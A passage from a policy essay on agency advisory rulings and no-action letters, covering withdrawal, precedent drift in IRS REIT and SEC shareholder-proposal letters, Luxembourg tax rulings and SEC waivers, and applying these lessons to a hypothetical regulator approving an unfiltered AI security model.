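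Making letters harder to withdraw may also make officials less willing to write them. An opponent of the 1970 recommendation from ACUS, the federal advisory body on procedure, predicted that staff would no longer dare to give quick, informal assurances if they had to publish reasons and treat the letters as precedent. That worry seems fair for a securities lawyer's routine question, but a developer about to build a service around a letter would probably accept a longer wait for an answer that is harder to withdraw.

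### Who can still take action

Even when an agency honours its letter, others remain free to act. Waldman, Lesnick and colleagues report in *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* that Florida's attorney general brought an antitrust suit in November 2025, while the Justice Department's letter to ISS was still in force. Other federal agencies also decide for themselves. SEC staff withdrew their no-action letters to ISS and a competitor in 2018 (*Proxy Advisors*, 2018), eight years before the Justice Department withdrew its letter to ISS.

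Stronger federal approval may not protect firms from state action. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that in 2025 CFTC staff cautioned registered firms that they still risked state regulatory action and litigation over sports contracts.

Morrison Foerster points out that a business review letter from the Antitrust Division binds neither private plaintiffs nor the courts. If a company's customers sue over a joint venture that the Division has cleared, the company can show the judge the letter, but the judge can still find the venture illegal.

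Congress can close this gap. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind Upstart's letters, protects a lender who acts in good faith on an official interpretation or approval, even if a court later finds it invalid. Upstart's letters did not give it that defence, because a no-action letter that only describes the bureau's enforcement plans is neither an official interpretation nor an approval.

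### What Loper Bright changed

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, a forty-year-old doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still give weight to the agency's view, especially if it is well reasoned and consistent over time.

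The end of Chevron deference changed less for case-specific rulings than for general rules. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), the Supreme Court had already refused that deference to customs rulings on individual imports. At the time, 46 offices were issuing 10,000 to 15,000 of these rulings a year. Judges in antitrust cases had also never deferred to the Antitrust Division on whether a company had broken the law, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) told other competition authorities.

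The bigger effect is indirect, because a ruling often applies a general rule that the agency wrote earlier, and judges can now reject that rule more easily. If they do, the ruling may lose its legal basis even though nobody has challenged the ruling itself. Judges also have little reason to respect an agency's latest reading of the law if the agency changes its reading with each administration.

A ruling's weight in court would therefore depend heavily on how Congress writes the AI statute. Under the "unreasonable risk" statute in the example of the 200 security firms, a regulator might rule that the service is lawful, and a judge in a later lawsuit could decide that the regulator had misunderstood "unreasonable". If Congress instead authorised the regulator to determine which risks are unreasonable, the judge would mostly check that the regulator had stayed within that authority and reasoned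 properly. *Loper Bright* allows such delegations. But a victim suing under state negligence law wouldn't need the federal statute, and could argue that the developer was careless whatever the regulator had decided.

### How dependable rulings are in practice

Lawyers treat American rulings as much more binding than they legally are. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor who interviewed agency officials and people in industry for a 2019 study, found that SEC no-action letters were highly reliable in practice, though only weakly so in law. According to the study, as quoted in *The New Frontier*, a firm can take a letter as a promise that the division's staff won't bring the transaction to the Commission for enforcement. Firms value the letters highly even though they probably couldn't hold the agency to that promise in court.

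*The New Frontier* also calls withdrawals rare but gives no count, and even an accurate count could mislead. Suppose an agency issues 100 letters, 95 for deals that close within weeks and five for services that run for years. If it withdraws one of the five, its overall withdrawal rate is 1 percent, but the rate for continuing services is 20 percent. Frontier AI deployments are continuing services, so the relevant comparisons for a developer are PredictIt and ISS, whose letters lasted eight and 39 years, but two cases can't establish a rate.

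Whether rulings reduce firms' uncertainty is even harder to establish. Companies made fewer than five business review requests a year from 2009 to 2019, according to Morrison Foerster, but the Division issued nine letters in 2020, when the pandemic made companies want more certainty. This suggests that firms expect a letter to help when the law or their circumstances are unusually unclear, but it doesn't show how much certainty they got. A proper test would compare similar firms with and without rulings, for instance on whether those with rulings later invested more or set aside less money for legal disputes. Parrillo's interviews are better evidence, but they mostly show that an agency can be believed without much law binding it if it has a long record of keeping its word, which a new AI regulator would not have.

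### One developer and several regulators

Suppose a federal AI regulator approves the developer's plan to offer 200 vetted security firms an unfiltered model. The FTC could still sue if the developer exaggerated its safeguards to customers. State attorneys general could sue under state law, and so could a hospital whose systems someone attacked with the model. If some of the 200 firms were in Europe, the developer would also have to satisfy European regulators.

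The ruling's value to the developer depends on how much of the enforcement risk comes from the AI regulator. As a rough illustration, suppose the AI regulator and three other bodies each have an independent 10 percent chance of taking action against the service within two years. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A ruling that stops the AI regulator from acting lowers this only to 27 percent. If the AI regulator instead had a 40 percent chance of acting, the same ruling would lower the total from 56 percent to 27 percent. The risks aren't actually independent, because one serious attack might prompt all four to act at once, and the ruling would then stop only the AI regulator.

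Regulators can also make incompatible demands. According to the *Monthly Monopoly Digest* (2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, the FTC has proposed a policy statement warning AI companies that models that address potential algorithmic bias could violate federal law, regardless of state law. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a state could then face FTC action, and a ruling from either regulator would not bind the other.

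The statute behind the health inspector general's programme partly addresses conflicts between agencies by requiring the inspector general to consult the attorney general before issuing an opinion. An AI regulator could likewise be required to consult the FTC and the export control agency and include any objections in the ruling. Rulings would take longer, but developers would at least learn about a conflict before launch.

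Congress could go further and protect developers from lawsuits over anything a ruling allowed. That would make a ruling very valuable to developers, but if the regulator had misjudged the danger, the hospital would bear the loss. A narrower version would shield the developer from fines and punitive damages but still let victims claim compensation. This seems better, because the developer earns money from the service and can insure against the claims.

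### Leaving room to withdraw

A ruling has to be firm enough for the developer to invest. If the regulator can cancel it at will, the hold-up problem returns. But if the regulator can't cancel it at all, it has to honor the ruling even after somebody discovers a new danger. A wrong ruling by an Australian tax official loses the treasury some money, while a wrong ruling on an AI model might leave the regulator unable to stop people from using the model for attacks until the ruling expired.

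Withdrawing a ruling only for the future, as France does, is a compromise that works well for a one-off deal, because the deal is over by the time the agency changes its mind and the taxpayer keeps the whole benefit. It gives much less protection to the developer of a continuing service. A developer might spend $12 million on vetting and monitoring and then earn $1 million a month. If the regulator withdraws the ruling after four months, the developer pays no penalty for the past but has lost $8 million.

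With 90 days' notice before a ruling is withdrawn, the developer would earn another $3 million and its customers could finish their work. But if attackers have found a way past the safeguards and succeed once a day, the notice period allows about 90 more attacks. The health inspector general can consult the requester about a reasonable time to wind down because a few more weeks of improper payments between a hospital and its doctors will rarely cause a disaster.

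An AI regulator therefore also needs the power to suspend a ruling in an emergency. The US Administrative Procedure Act provides a model. It normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to put things right before withdrawing the licence, but it makes an exception where public health, interest or safety requires it. If other courts follow the Fifth Circuit in treating no-action letters as licences, the same exception should cover those letters.

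A regulator might call every change of mind an emergency. To prevent this, the ruling could list the events that allow suspension, such as a stolen account or a test in which more than 1 percent of attempts got past a block. The regulator would have to give its reasons when it suspended the ruling, which the CFTC's staff failed to do with PredictIt. The suspension could lapse after, say, 14 days unless officials who took no part in the decision, like those on the French panel, confirmed it. A small AI agency might struggle to find six uninvolved specialists, but two or three would be enough.

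Instead of closing the whole service, the regulator could suspend permission for one customer, or lower the limit on scans while the developer repairs a filter. It could also promise to let the ruling run for at least a year despite ordinary changes of policy, which is how long this developer needs to recover its costs.

Suspending a voluntary ruling removes the developer's protection from enforcement but doesn't stop it from running the model. To shut down a dangerous service quickly, the regulator would need a separate legal power to order a halt.

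## How single rulings turn into general law

Other firms' lawyers can read a published ruling even if it applies to only one requester. Precedent drift starts when a lawyer whose client has a similar plan cites the ruling and argues that the small differences don't matter. The official handling the new request compares it with the last plan the agency approved, because that is quicker than starting again from the statute and because the agency would look arbitrary if it treated two similar firms differently. If the official can't say why the difference matters, the agency approves the plan, and the next lawyer cites that approval. After a dozen such approvals, the agency may be allowing something that it would have refused as a first request, and that no legislature or public rulemaking would have authorized.

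Taxpayers often withdraw requests that the IRS is about to refuse, so their lawyers have many published approvals to cite, while the agency has few refusals to cite in reply.

### What counts as real property

A real estate investment trust, or REIT, is a company that generally avoids corporate tax, so only its shareholders pay tax on its profits. In return, at least 75 percent of its assets by value must be real estate, cash or government securities. A company that owns a network of towers or cables can therefore save a lot of tax if the network counts as real property.

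A 1962 regulation defined real property as land, buildings and "other inherently permanent structures", and excluded assets "accessory to the operation of a business", such as machinery. Between 1969 and 1975 the IRS published rulings on a few doubtful cases, including railway property, mobile homes and air rights. According to the IRS's *Definition of Real Estate Investment Trust Real Property* (2016), real estate investment trusts then bought assets that neither the regulation nor those rulings mentioned, and some trusts asked for private letters, which, as usual, no other trust could rely on.

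In letters from 2007, 2009 and 2010, the IRS accepted data centres as assets that real estate investment trusts (REITs) could hold, and The Tax Adviser was already treating the letters as a series. In 2013, after many requests about data centres, mobile-phone towers, billboards and other assets that trusts had not traditionally owned, the agency put such requests on hold to make sure its approach was "uniform and consistent", according to projectfinance.law's *REIT Conversions*. When it resumed ruling, it had published nothing about the review or its conclusions, according to Skadden's *IRS Completes Review of REIT Ruling Standards and Resumes Issuing Rulings* (2013).

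More approvals followed. Nareit, the trusts' trade association, lists letters on fibre-optic cable and steel storage racks in *Private Letter Rulings for Government Relations Committee Meeting Discussion*. In 2015 the IRS approved ski-lift towers, a ruling that JD Supra's *Ski Lift Towers Held to Be Good REIT* called "not particularly surprising". Someone who had read only the 1962 regulation might not have expected it, because a lift tower is both a permanent structure and part of a machine.

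Tax lawyers disagree about whether the definition changed. Keator (2019) wrote in *REITs and the Expanding Universe of "Rents from Real Property"* that several letters had expanded it. Skadden denied in 2013 that recent conversions of companies into trusts resulted from any change in the definition. Mondaq's *REIT Spinoffs* describes the letters as applying an old standard to new circumstances, and notes that Congress itself has repeatedly widened what trusts may do. Both accounts can be true, because the wording stayed the same for more than fifty years while officials answered many questions about where "structure" ends and "machinery" begins. Judging by the published letters, most of the answers favoured the trusts.

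Akin Gump's *Solar REIT Qualification a Long Putt* speculated that the IRS had trouble explaining why solar panels on the ground were not real estate after it had approved electric transmission systems and data storage centres. It predicted that the agency would keep its earlier positions but go no further. This is a lawyer's guess about officials' thinking, but it describes the step in precedent drift where staff run out of reasons to refuse.

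The IRS set out its reasoning in a general rule, which it proposed in May 2014 and made final in August 2016. Under the rule, a structure other than a building qualifies only if it has a passive function, such as support or shelter, and no active one, such as producing or converting something. Solar panels that generate power for sale don't qualify because they convert sunlight into electricity, but the mounts beneath them do. Panels that mainly serve the trust's own office building can count as part of that building, and a data centre's built-in electrical system can count as part of the data centre.

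The rulemaking therefore kept much of what the letters had allowed, which is evidence against the idea that drift had produced a result no rulemaker would have chosen. But by 2016 trusts had owned data centres and towers for years, and disqualifying those assets would have been costly. The IRS drew the line at solar, where trusts had less to lose. The record doesn't show what the IRS would have decided in 2007 without earlier letters.

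The IRS also kept issuing letters. In 2021 it treated payments for capacity on a trust's fibre-optic cables as rent, according to EY's *IRS rules payments to REIT for use of fiber optic cable capacity* (2021). In May 2026 Nareit (2026) asked for general guidance on data centres under construction, including whether deposits paid for building materials count as cash.

### Cracker Barrel and the letters that followed

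Shareholders of an American company can propose resolutions for its annual meeting, and the SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires the company to print qualifying proposals in the voting materials it sends to shareholders. The company may leave out a proposal about its "ordinary business operations", but since 1976 the SEC has made an exception for proposals on significant policy issues, such as whether a utility should build a nuclear power plant. A company that wants to leave out a proposal has usually asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter.

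In 1991 the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel began dismissing gay employees under an openly discriminatory policy. Shareholders proposed that the board ban such discrimination. In 1992 the SEC's staff let the company leave the proposal out of its proxy materials and announced that it would treat all proposals about a company's general workforce the same way, even those tied to a social issue. The Commission affirmed this position in 1993. In 1998, after asking for public comment, it abandoned the position and told its staff to go back to deciding case by case.

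In Cracker Barrel, the staff wrote a general rule into a single letter. Afterwards, general rules also developed in small steps. Steel's *The Underground Rulification of the Ordinary Business Operations Exclusion* examined the letters that the staff wrote to Fortune 500 companies in the 2015 season. In 57 of them, the staff decided whether a proposal concerned ordinary business, and in 49 of those it assigned the proposal to a named category. Proposals in the same category always got the same outcome. Companies could leave out all twelve proposals on "employee policy" but had to print all four on climate change.

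The perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems, because eleven of the categories contained only one proposal and so couldn't show inconsistency. The staff also chose the category and the outcome in the same letter, so it could have picked a label to suit the answer. For example, it excluded proposals on "general employee compensation" but not those on "senior executive compensation", and it had to decide which label fit a proposal about both. Steel's better evidence is that the staff used nearly identical wording year after year. It excluded proposals about television programming in almost the same words in 2006, 2009, 2013 and 2015, which looks like following a rule, despite what the Commission said in 1998.

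The staff also changed its general approach when the presidency changed hands. In bulletins from 2017 to 2019, during President Trump's first term, it asked whether a policy issue was significant to the particular company. In November 2021, under President Biden, it rescinded those bulletins and asked whether the issue was significant to society. In February 2025, with Trump back in office, it rescinded the 2021 bulletin and returned to the company-specific test. The Commission didn't amend the ordinary-business exclusion to make any of these changes.

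The two chains of rulings behaved differently, probably because of who took part. Only the taxpayer argues before the IRS, and the letters mostly moved in the taxpayer's favor. In the SEC's process the shareholder can answer the company, and whichever side loses will press for a reversal under the next administration. If an AI regulator heard only from developers, its rulings would probably drift in their favor.

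### What courts have made of the letters

*Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (Nagy, 1998) found that many courts accepted no-action letters as definitive readings of securities law without analysing the law themselves. Nagy considered this unjustified and proposed that judges first ask, among other things, how well the staff had reasoned, whether their view had been consistent and whether the full Commission had approved it. Steel reports that courts have since moved towards treating the letters as persuasive at most. By Nagy's tests, the shareholder letters deserve little weight because they are often two paragraphs long, the Commission rarely reviews them, and the staff are experts in securities law, not social policy.

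Judges have built law out of letters from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2014 Trinity Wall Street, a church that owned shares in Walmart, wanted the board to oversee decisions on selling products that endanger public safety, such as guns with high-capacity magazines. The SEC staff let Walmart leave the proposal out of its proxy materials. A district court disagreed, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Walmart in 2015. The majority relied partly on a series of staff letters, from which it drew something close to a fixed rule that companies may exclude proposals about selling particular products. The staff then published a bulletin preferring the reasoning of the panel's third judge, who had reached the same result without that rule.

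Twenty years earlier, the Second Circuit held in *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (1995) that the SEC could adopt the Cracker Barrel position without public comment, because no-action letters were not rules and "do not impose or fix a legal relationship". A later court nevertheless found a rule in the letters, even though they had not gone through the procedure for making rules.

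Courts seldom get the chance to correct the staff. Steel counted more than 200 staff decisions on shareholder proposals in the 2015 season and found only one lawsuit.

### The SEC stops answering

On 17 November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that, until the end of September 2026, it would stop giving substantive answers to most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. According to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025), the staff cited a shortage of time and resources after a long government shutdown. It would still rule on whether a proposal was improper under state law. For other requests, a company could state that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, and the staff would reply that it did not object.

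On 14 August 2026 the staff ended both practices and set no date for resuming them. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* quotes one of its reasons, the "extensive body of guidance" that companies and shareholders already had. That guidance includes old letters. A&O Shearman's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Relief Process* says past responses keep their value as precedent, but the staff no longer issues new letters that could correct them.

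Companies did not rush to exclude proposals after the first announcement. *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals* (Hunter, 2026) cites a count in which 66 percent of known proposals had reached the ballot by mid-June 2026, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Shareholders filed six federal lawsuits over exclusions, and five ended in their favour. Companies may have held back from excluding proposals because they could no longer point to a staff letter if a shareholder sued.

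In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on shareholder proposals. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (SEC, 2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has drawn the agency into judgments about state law. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) says the rule has ended up "effectively supplanting" state law on the subject. This is in effect a complaint about drift, though Atkins wants states to govern shareholder proposals. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) shows that on 1 December opponents were still preparing to lobby Congress against the plan.

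### Law without public comment

When an American agency writes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish a proposal and invite comments from anyone, a procedure called notice and comment. Individual rulings skip this procedure, so a general rule that develops from many of them skips it too. Steel objects that unelected staff settle the rights of companies and shareholders this way without significant public participation. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that often sues federal agencies, similarly argued to the Fifth Circuit that agencies can effectively bind private parties through staff letters, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions*. The group was especially concerned about letters that contradict earlier policy without explaining why.

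Warren Baker gives the usual reply, that an agency may have to decide single cases until it knows enough to write a rule. The REIT rule supports this, since officials drafting a definition in 1975 could hardly have described a data centre, but by 2014 they could include one as a worked example.

But the IRS also learned things from public comment that it had missed in four decades of rulings. Under its draft rule, real property could not "transport" anything. Commenters pointed out that the draft also listed railway tracks and tunnels as real property, and both help to transport goods. In the final rule, the IRS explained that "transport" means causing something to move, and that providing a route or conduit is passive. The IRS also heard from people who did not run trusts, including some who feared that the rule would encourage building over water and harm fish habitats. It rejected that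 argument, but nobody would have raised it in a taxpayer's private request.

Baker's reply justifies case-by-case rulings only if the agency eventually writes the general rule. The IRS published its last general ruling in the series in 1975 and proposed a new definition 39 years later. The SEC took six years to reverse its position in Cracker Barrel. An AI regulator would have to learn from its rulings much faster than either agency did.

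### Five requests for a security model

The example of the 200 security firms shows how drift could happen with AI. As before, a thief using one of the 5,000 accounts could scan 50 programs an hour for four hours before the developer's staff noticed. If one account in a thousand is stolen each year, the regulator should expect five thefts and 1,000 hostile scans a year.

Suppose the regulator approves this service and publishes the ruling, and four other developers with similar models then apply one after another, each citing the previous ruling.

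| Request | What is wider than in the previous ruling | Accounts | Scans per theft | Hostile scans a year | Total for all services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point: 200 firms | 5,000 | 50 × 4 = 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Users: 300 firms | 7,500 | 50 × 4 = 200 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | Access: 75 programs an hour | 7,500 | 75 × 4 = 300 | 2,250 | 4,750 |
| 4 | Autonomy: the model works unattended, so staff take six hours to notice misuse | 7,500 | 75 × 6 = 450 | 3,375 | 8,125 |
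| 5 | Users: security teams at banks and hospitals as well | 11,250 | 75 × 6 = 450 | 5,063 | 13,188 |

Each request raises the expected number of hostile scans by half. The second developer can say that its extra firms passed the same vetting, and the fifth can say that a hospital's own security team is at least as trustworthy as a contractor. If the regulator compares each plan only with the previous one, it has no better reason to refuse the fifth plan than the second, although the fifth service carries five times the risk of the first.

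Suppose the first ruling had set a cumulative limit that barred any later service from exceeding three times the original risk, or 3,000 hostile scans a year. The limit would stop the fourth request, but that developer could still qualify by improving its monitoring. If its staff noticed misuse within five hours instead of six, the service's risk would fall to about 2,810 hostile scans a year.

A limit on each service still doesn't account for all five running at once. Together they produce about 13,200 hostile scans a year, 13 times what the regulator accepted in its first ruling. A limit of 4,000 on the total would stop the third request, but it would penalise whichever developer came last, even if its service was safer than the ones already running.

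In the fourth request, the model works unattended, a change that the number of scans doesn't fully capture. A thief would no longer have to know what to do with the flaws the model finds, because the model may be able to take the next step alone. The regulator should treat the first increase in autonomy as a new question, even if the number of scans stays under the limit.

### Ways to limit drift

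IRS rulings drifted into general law even though they carried clauses denying them force as precedent. These clauses do stop other firms from claiming the same treatment as a right, which makes it easier for an agency to change course. When the IRS adopted its 2016 rule, it revoked inconsistent letters for the future and had no obligation to trusts that had relied only on letters issued to others. The SEC undercut its own disclaimers with a rule that asked companies to cite earlier letters as authority.

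A regulator would do better to explain in each ruling which facts decided it and describe the nearest plan it would have refused. In the first AI ruling, for example, it could say that it would not have approved a model that worked unattended. Staff handling the fourth request would then have a reason to refuse it.

Lawyers can still draw arguments from a ruling after it expires. If staff renew the first developer's ruling by comparing it with the fifth, the renewal will be wider than the original. Expiry helps if staff start again from the statute and look at what has gone wrong since the ruling. Expiry would also make a limit on the total less unfair, because older services would have to compete for room with newer and perhaps safer ones. Short terms suit AI better than property. A trust that has bought thousands of towers can't easily change its business every two years, but a developer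 will probably want to replace its model by then anyway.

When an agency converts its rulings into a general rule, the public can take part and the agency can openly reject a line of rulings. Steel recommends that the SEC adopt what legal scholars call a catalogue, a list of specific examples with a general clause for similar cases, and update it through notice and comment. The 2016 REIT rule has much the same form, listing assets that qualify and factors for judging the rest. But an agency has to repeat this process. Seventeen years after the SEC restored case-by-case judgment, its staff was again sorting proposals into fixed categories.

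The AI statute should also set a deadline for writing a general rule, since an agency that keeps getting requests for rulings can put off the rule for decades. It might require a proposed rule after five rulings on the same question or after two years, whichever comes first. Notice and comment took the IRS 27 months for the REIT rule, long enough for several generations of AI models. While the regulator works on the rule, it could keep approving plans within the limits of earlier rulings but refuse to widen those limits.

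Reviewing the whole series of rulings is quicker. The IRS did this in 2013, when it paused its rulings on unusual property, but outsiders couldn't tell what it had decided or whether anything had changed. An AI regulator should publish the result of its review and assign the review to people who didn't write the rulings. The official handling the fifth request would see an increase from 3,375 hostile scans to 5,063, while a reviewer with all five files would see the total of 13,188.

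## Favouritism, secrecy and capture

The IRS published its letter rulings, so anyone could see how it applied its definition of real property to new assets. If an agency keeps its rulings secret, only its staff and the requesters know what it has allowed, and outsiders can't tell a fair ruling from a favour.

A case-specific ruling can help one firm alone. Large firms also influence general rules, by lobbying and commenting on drafts, but a rule that helps one firm usually helps its competitors as well, and opponents can comment on the same draft. Competitors may never hear of a request for a ruling, and nobody involved represents the people who would bear the risk. The official works from facts the firm selected, and often from a legal analysis its advisers wrote. The same few advisers come back with new clients, so they learn what each official will accept, and the official may want to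 stay on good terms with them.

A government normally wants to collect tax, so its tax officials should be hard to win over. In *Avoiding Scandals Through Tax Rulings Transparency*, Lederman (2023) points out that this changes when a government can earn money by helping companies avoid tax in other countries. Luxembourg did this on a large scale.

### The Luxembourg rulings

In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published 548 Luxembourg tax rulings. The accounting firm PwC had proposed the deals on behalf of more than 340 companies, according to the ICIJ. Luxembourg had approved most of them between 2008 and 2010, The Irish Times' *Exposed* reported. A second leak that December showed that EY, Deloitte and KPMG had also brokered rulings, according to the ICIJ's *Luxembourg Leaks*. Two later OECD reports gave different counts of Luxembourg's rulings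 from 2010 to early 2016, 5,600 and 1,922.

*The Untold Tale of a Tax Rulings Haven* (Lederman, 2024) reports that Marius Kohl ran the tax office for holding companies for 22 years and could approve requests alone. Omri Marian, a tax scholar, studied 172 of the leaked rulings and found that Kohl had signed every one, about 40 percent of them on the day the adviser submitted the request. Requests were commonly 20 to 100 pages long. The adviser supplied the legal analysis, and Kohl accepted it word for word in a standard paragraph.

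Lederman found that 73 percent of the requests in Marian's sample were dated on a Wednesday. This fits the court testimony of Raphaël Halet, a former PwC employee, who said that the firm sent Kohl 30 to 40 requests every Wednesday and got most of them back the same day. Halet also testified that PwC kept government letterhead in its office for printing the final versions. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked Kohl how he checked the prices that companies reported, he raised a wet thumb and admitted that he couldn't verify them.

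The same-day approvals are weaker evidence than they look, because advisers could meet Kohl before filing and change a plan he disliked. The written request may only have recorded what they had already agreed. Such meetings could also explain why Luxembourg refused none of the pricing agreements that companies requested in 2012 and 2013, but nobody outside them could check how hard Kohl had pressed the advisers.

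Luxembourg's tax rate at the time was about 29 percent, but a ruling could shrink the income it applied to. Luxembourg agreed to tax only 0.25 percent of certain income that FedEx passed through the country. The tax on €100 million of such income would be €72,500 instead of €29 million. Many rulings also dealt with loans that one country treated as debt and another as shares. The company could then deduct a payment as interest in one country and receive it as an untaxed dividend in the other.

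It's less clear that the companies had captured the tax office. The structures Kohl approved reportedly produced up to 80 percent of Luxembourg's €1.5 billion in annual corporate tax revenue. In 1997 a report on tax fraud advised the responsible minister to follow the office's agreements more closely. Its author left that page out of the public version, but Jean-Claude Juncker, then prime minister and finance minister, reportedly received a copy. Luxembourg may simply have chosen a policy that benefited its own treasury at the expense of other countries. A country that hosts a leading AI developer could have a similar incentive, since it would gain the tax revenue and jobs while many victims of a cyberattack would live elsewhere.

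### The European Commission's cases

The European Commission can act against state aid, which is a selective advantage that a government gives to particular firms and that distorts competition and trade within the EU. From 2014 the Commission used this power against tax rulings for individual companies, though it can't strike down a ruling just because the tax is low.

| Company | Country that gave the ruling | Commission's finding | Final result |
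|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | Netherlands | Unlawful aid of €20–30 million (2015) | Commission lost in 2019 |
| Fiat | Luxembourg | Unlawful aid of €20–30 million (2015) | Commission lost in 2022 |
| Apple | Ireland | Unlawful aid of up to €13 billion (2016) | Commission won in 2024 |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | Unlawful aid of about €250 million (2017) | Commission lost in 2023 |

In Apple's case, Irish rulings from 1991 and 2007 let two subsidiaries assign most of their profits to head offices that had no staff or premises. The EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision in 2020, but the Court of Justice restored it in September 2024 and ended the case.

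Under the arm's-length principle, companies in the same group should charge each other what unrelated companies would. The Commission lost the Fiat case because it had applied its own version of this principle when it should have applied Luxembourg's tax law. It lost to Amazon for a similar reason. In the Starbucks case, the General Court found that the Commission had identified faults in the Dutch calculation without showing that they lowered the tax.

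These defeats show how hard it is to prove a favour without a clear standard, though they don't establish that the rulings were fair. If an AI statute forbade "unreasonable risk" and the regulator never said how much risk it accepted, a competitor could hardly prove that another developer had received special treatment. Proof may also come very late, as in the Apple case, which ended 33 years after the first ruling. The Apple judgment doesn't prove capture either, because a government can deliberately grant unlawful aid to attract employers.

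### Sharing rulings between tax authorities

Since 2017, EU tax authorities have had to send each other information about cross-border rulings every six months, including the company's name and the amount of the transaction. They don't automatically send the ruling itself, though another country can ask for it. The OECD runs a similar exchange that includes the United States, but it covers fewer kinds of ruling and doesn't require amounts. For that exchange, the IRS includes some letter rulings and only those pricing agreements that involve no other government, which made up 25 of the 124 it signed in 2021.

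The exchange helps a country that may be losing tax because of another country's ruling, but not the company's competitors or the public, who see none of the information. EU governments also kept company names and summaries from the Commission and let it use the data only to check that the exchange works. They probably wanted to prevent more state aid cases.

Luxembourg almost stopped issuing rulings after these changes. The OECD's figure of 1,922 rulings from January 2010 to March 2016 is an average of about 308 a year. Luxembourg then issued 18 in 2017, three in 2019 and none in 2020. But Lederman found no similar collapse in other countries that had to exchange the same information. Belgium, France and Germany stayed roughly level, and in 2019 the Netherlands issued more than it had in the past.

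Luxembourg had also changed its own procedure. Kohl retired in October 2013. From 2015, a committee decided on business requests, charged €3,000 to €10,000 for each and limited rulings to five years. The tax administration refused 16 percent of letter ruling requests in 2015 and 38 percent in 2020. Later EU rules against mismatched loans removed a main reason for wanting a Luxembourg ruling. The exchange may have contributed to the decline, but the comparison with other countries suggests it wasn't the main cause.

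### Waivers for firms that broke securities law

The journalists published only rulings that Luxembourg had approved, so the leak can't show whether large clients did better than small ones. Some American evidence on this comes from SEC waivers. A firm that breaks securities law can automatically lose certain privileges, such as an easier way to raise money from private investors, but it can ask the SEC to waive the loss for good cause. Like an advisory ruling, a waiver is a decision officials make about a single firm at its request, though it doesn't interpret the law.

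*Waiving Disqualification*, a 2015 study by the law professor Urska Velikonja, examined these waivers. It drew on a database of SEC enforcement actions that covered more than 15,000 defendants by 2019 (Velikonja 2019). Large financial firms received 81.6 percent of the waivers granted between July 2003 and December 2014, and many recipients had broken the law before, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck.

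In Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018), a later analysis with Velikonja found that major banks and investment firms had received most of the nearly 200 waivers granted in ten years. Over the same period, the SEC settled 565 cases in which the firm closed or lost trading privileges, and nearly all of those firms were smaller.

Knight objected that the study had no data on how many firms had asked for waivers, or which ones. This gap is serious because large firms could receive most of the waivers with or without favouritism. If large firms made 164 requests and small firms made 36, and the SEC granted half of each, large firms would receive 82 of the 100 waivers despite equal treatment. They would also receive 82 of 100 if each group made 100 requests and the SEC granted 82 to large firms and 18 to small ones, but a large firm's request would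 then be more than four times as likely to succeed as a small firm's. Knight also cited a speech in which the SEC's chair said the agency had recently approved only about half of the requests for two types of waiver.

Even a difference in success rates between large and small firms might have an explanation other than favouritism. A small firm that loses its privileges may have been entirely fraudulent, while a violation at a large bank may involve one department out of hundreds. Punishing the whole bank would also hurt uninvolved customers, which is the leniency problem again. To show favouritism, a researcher would have to compare large and small firms that had committed similar violations and made similar requests.

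The timing of the waivers is more suspicious. Winters (2026), in *Reframing the SEC's Disqualification Waiver Decision-Making Process To Protect the Public Interest*, notes that SEC staff often grant them around the time the firm settles its case. The firm can then bargain over both at once, perhaps accepting a larger fine to keep its privileges. Winters wants the staff to decide each waiver separately on its merits.

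The SEC has moved the other way. In 2019 its chairman let firms make a single settlement offer covering both the violation and the waiver, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Chairman Announces Significant Changes to Commission Procedures* (2019). Under Atkins, the agency has returned to considering the two together, according to Bressler's *SEC Enforcement Chair Atkins Revitalizes Opportunity for Simultaneous Consideration of Waiver Requests*. Bressler defends waivers themselves, arguing that they let the law keep broad disqualifications while sparing firms that aren't really bad actors.

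Different answers to two firms that asked the same question are better evidence of unequal treatment. In 1955 Remington Rand, IBM's main competitor, obtained a secret IRS ruling that its business machines were exempt from a ten percent tax. IBM heard about the ruling from customers and asked for the same one. It didn't get it, so it sued, and won in 1965. The IRS had plainly been inconsistent, but IBM's size hadn't helped it, and nothing in the case shows that Remington Rand had captured the IRS.

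The proven cases of outright corruption involve individuals. In Australia, for example, an assistant tax commissioner used his position to obtain private rulings for companies in which he had a financial interest. There is also evidence of political interference. In 1953, a US congressional investigation found six cases in which senior Treasury officials had intervened for taxpayers, four of them involving rulings. It concluded that publishing the rulings might have deterred the officials.

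### Secret rulings, published rulings and private talks

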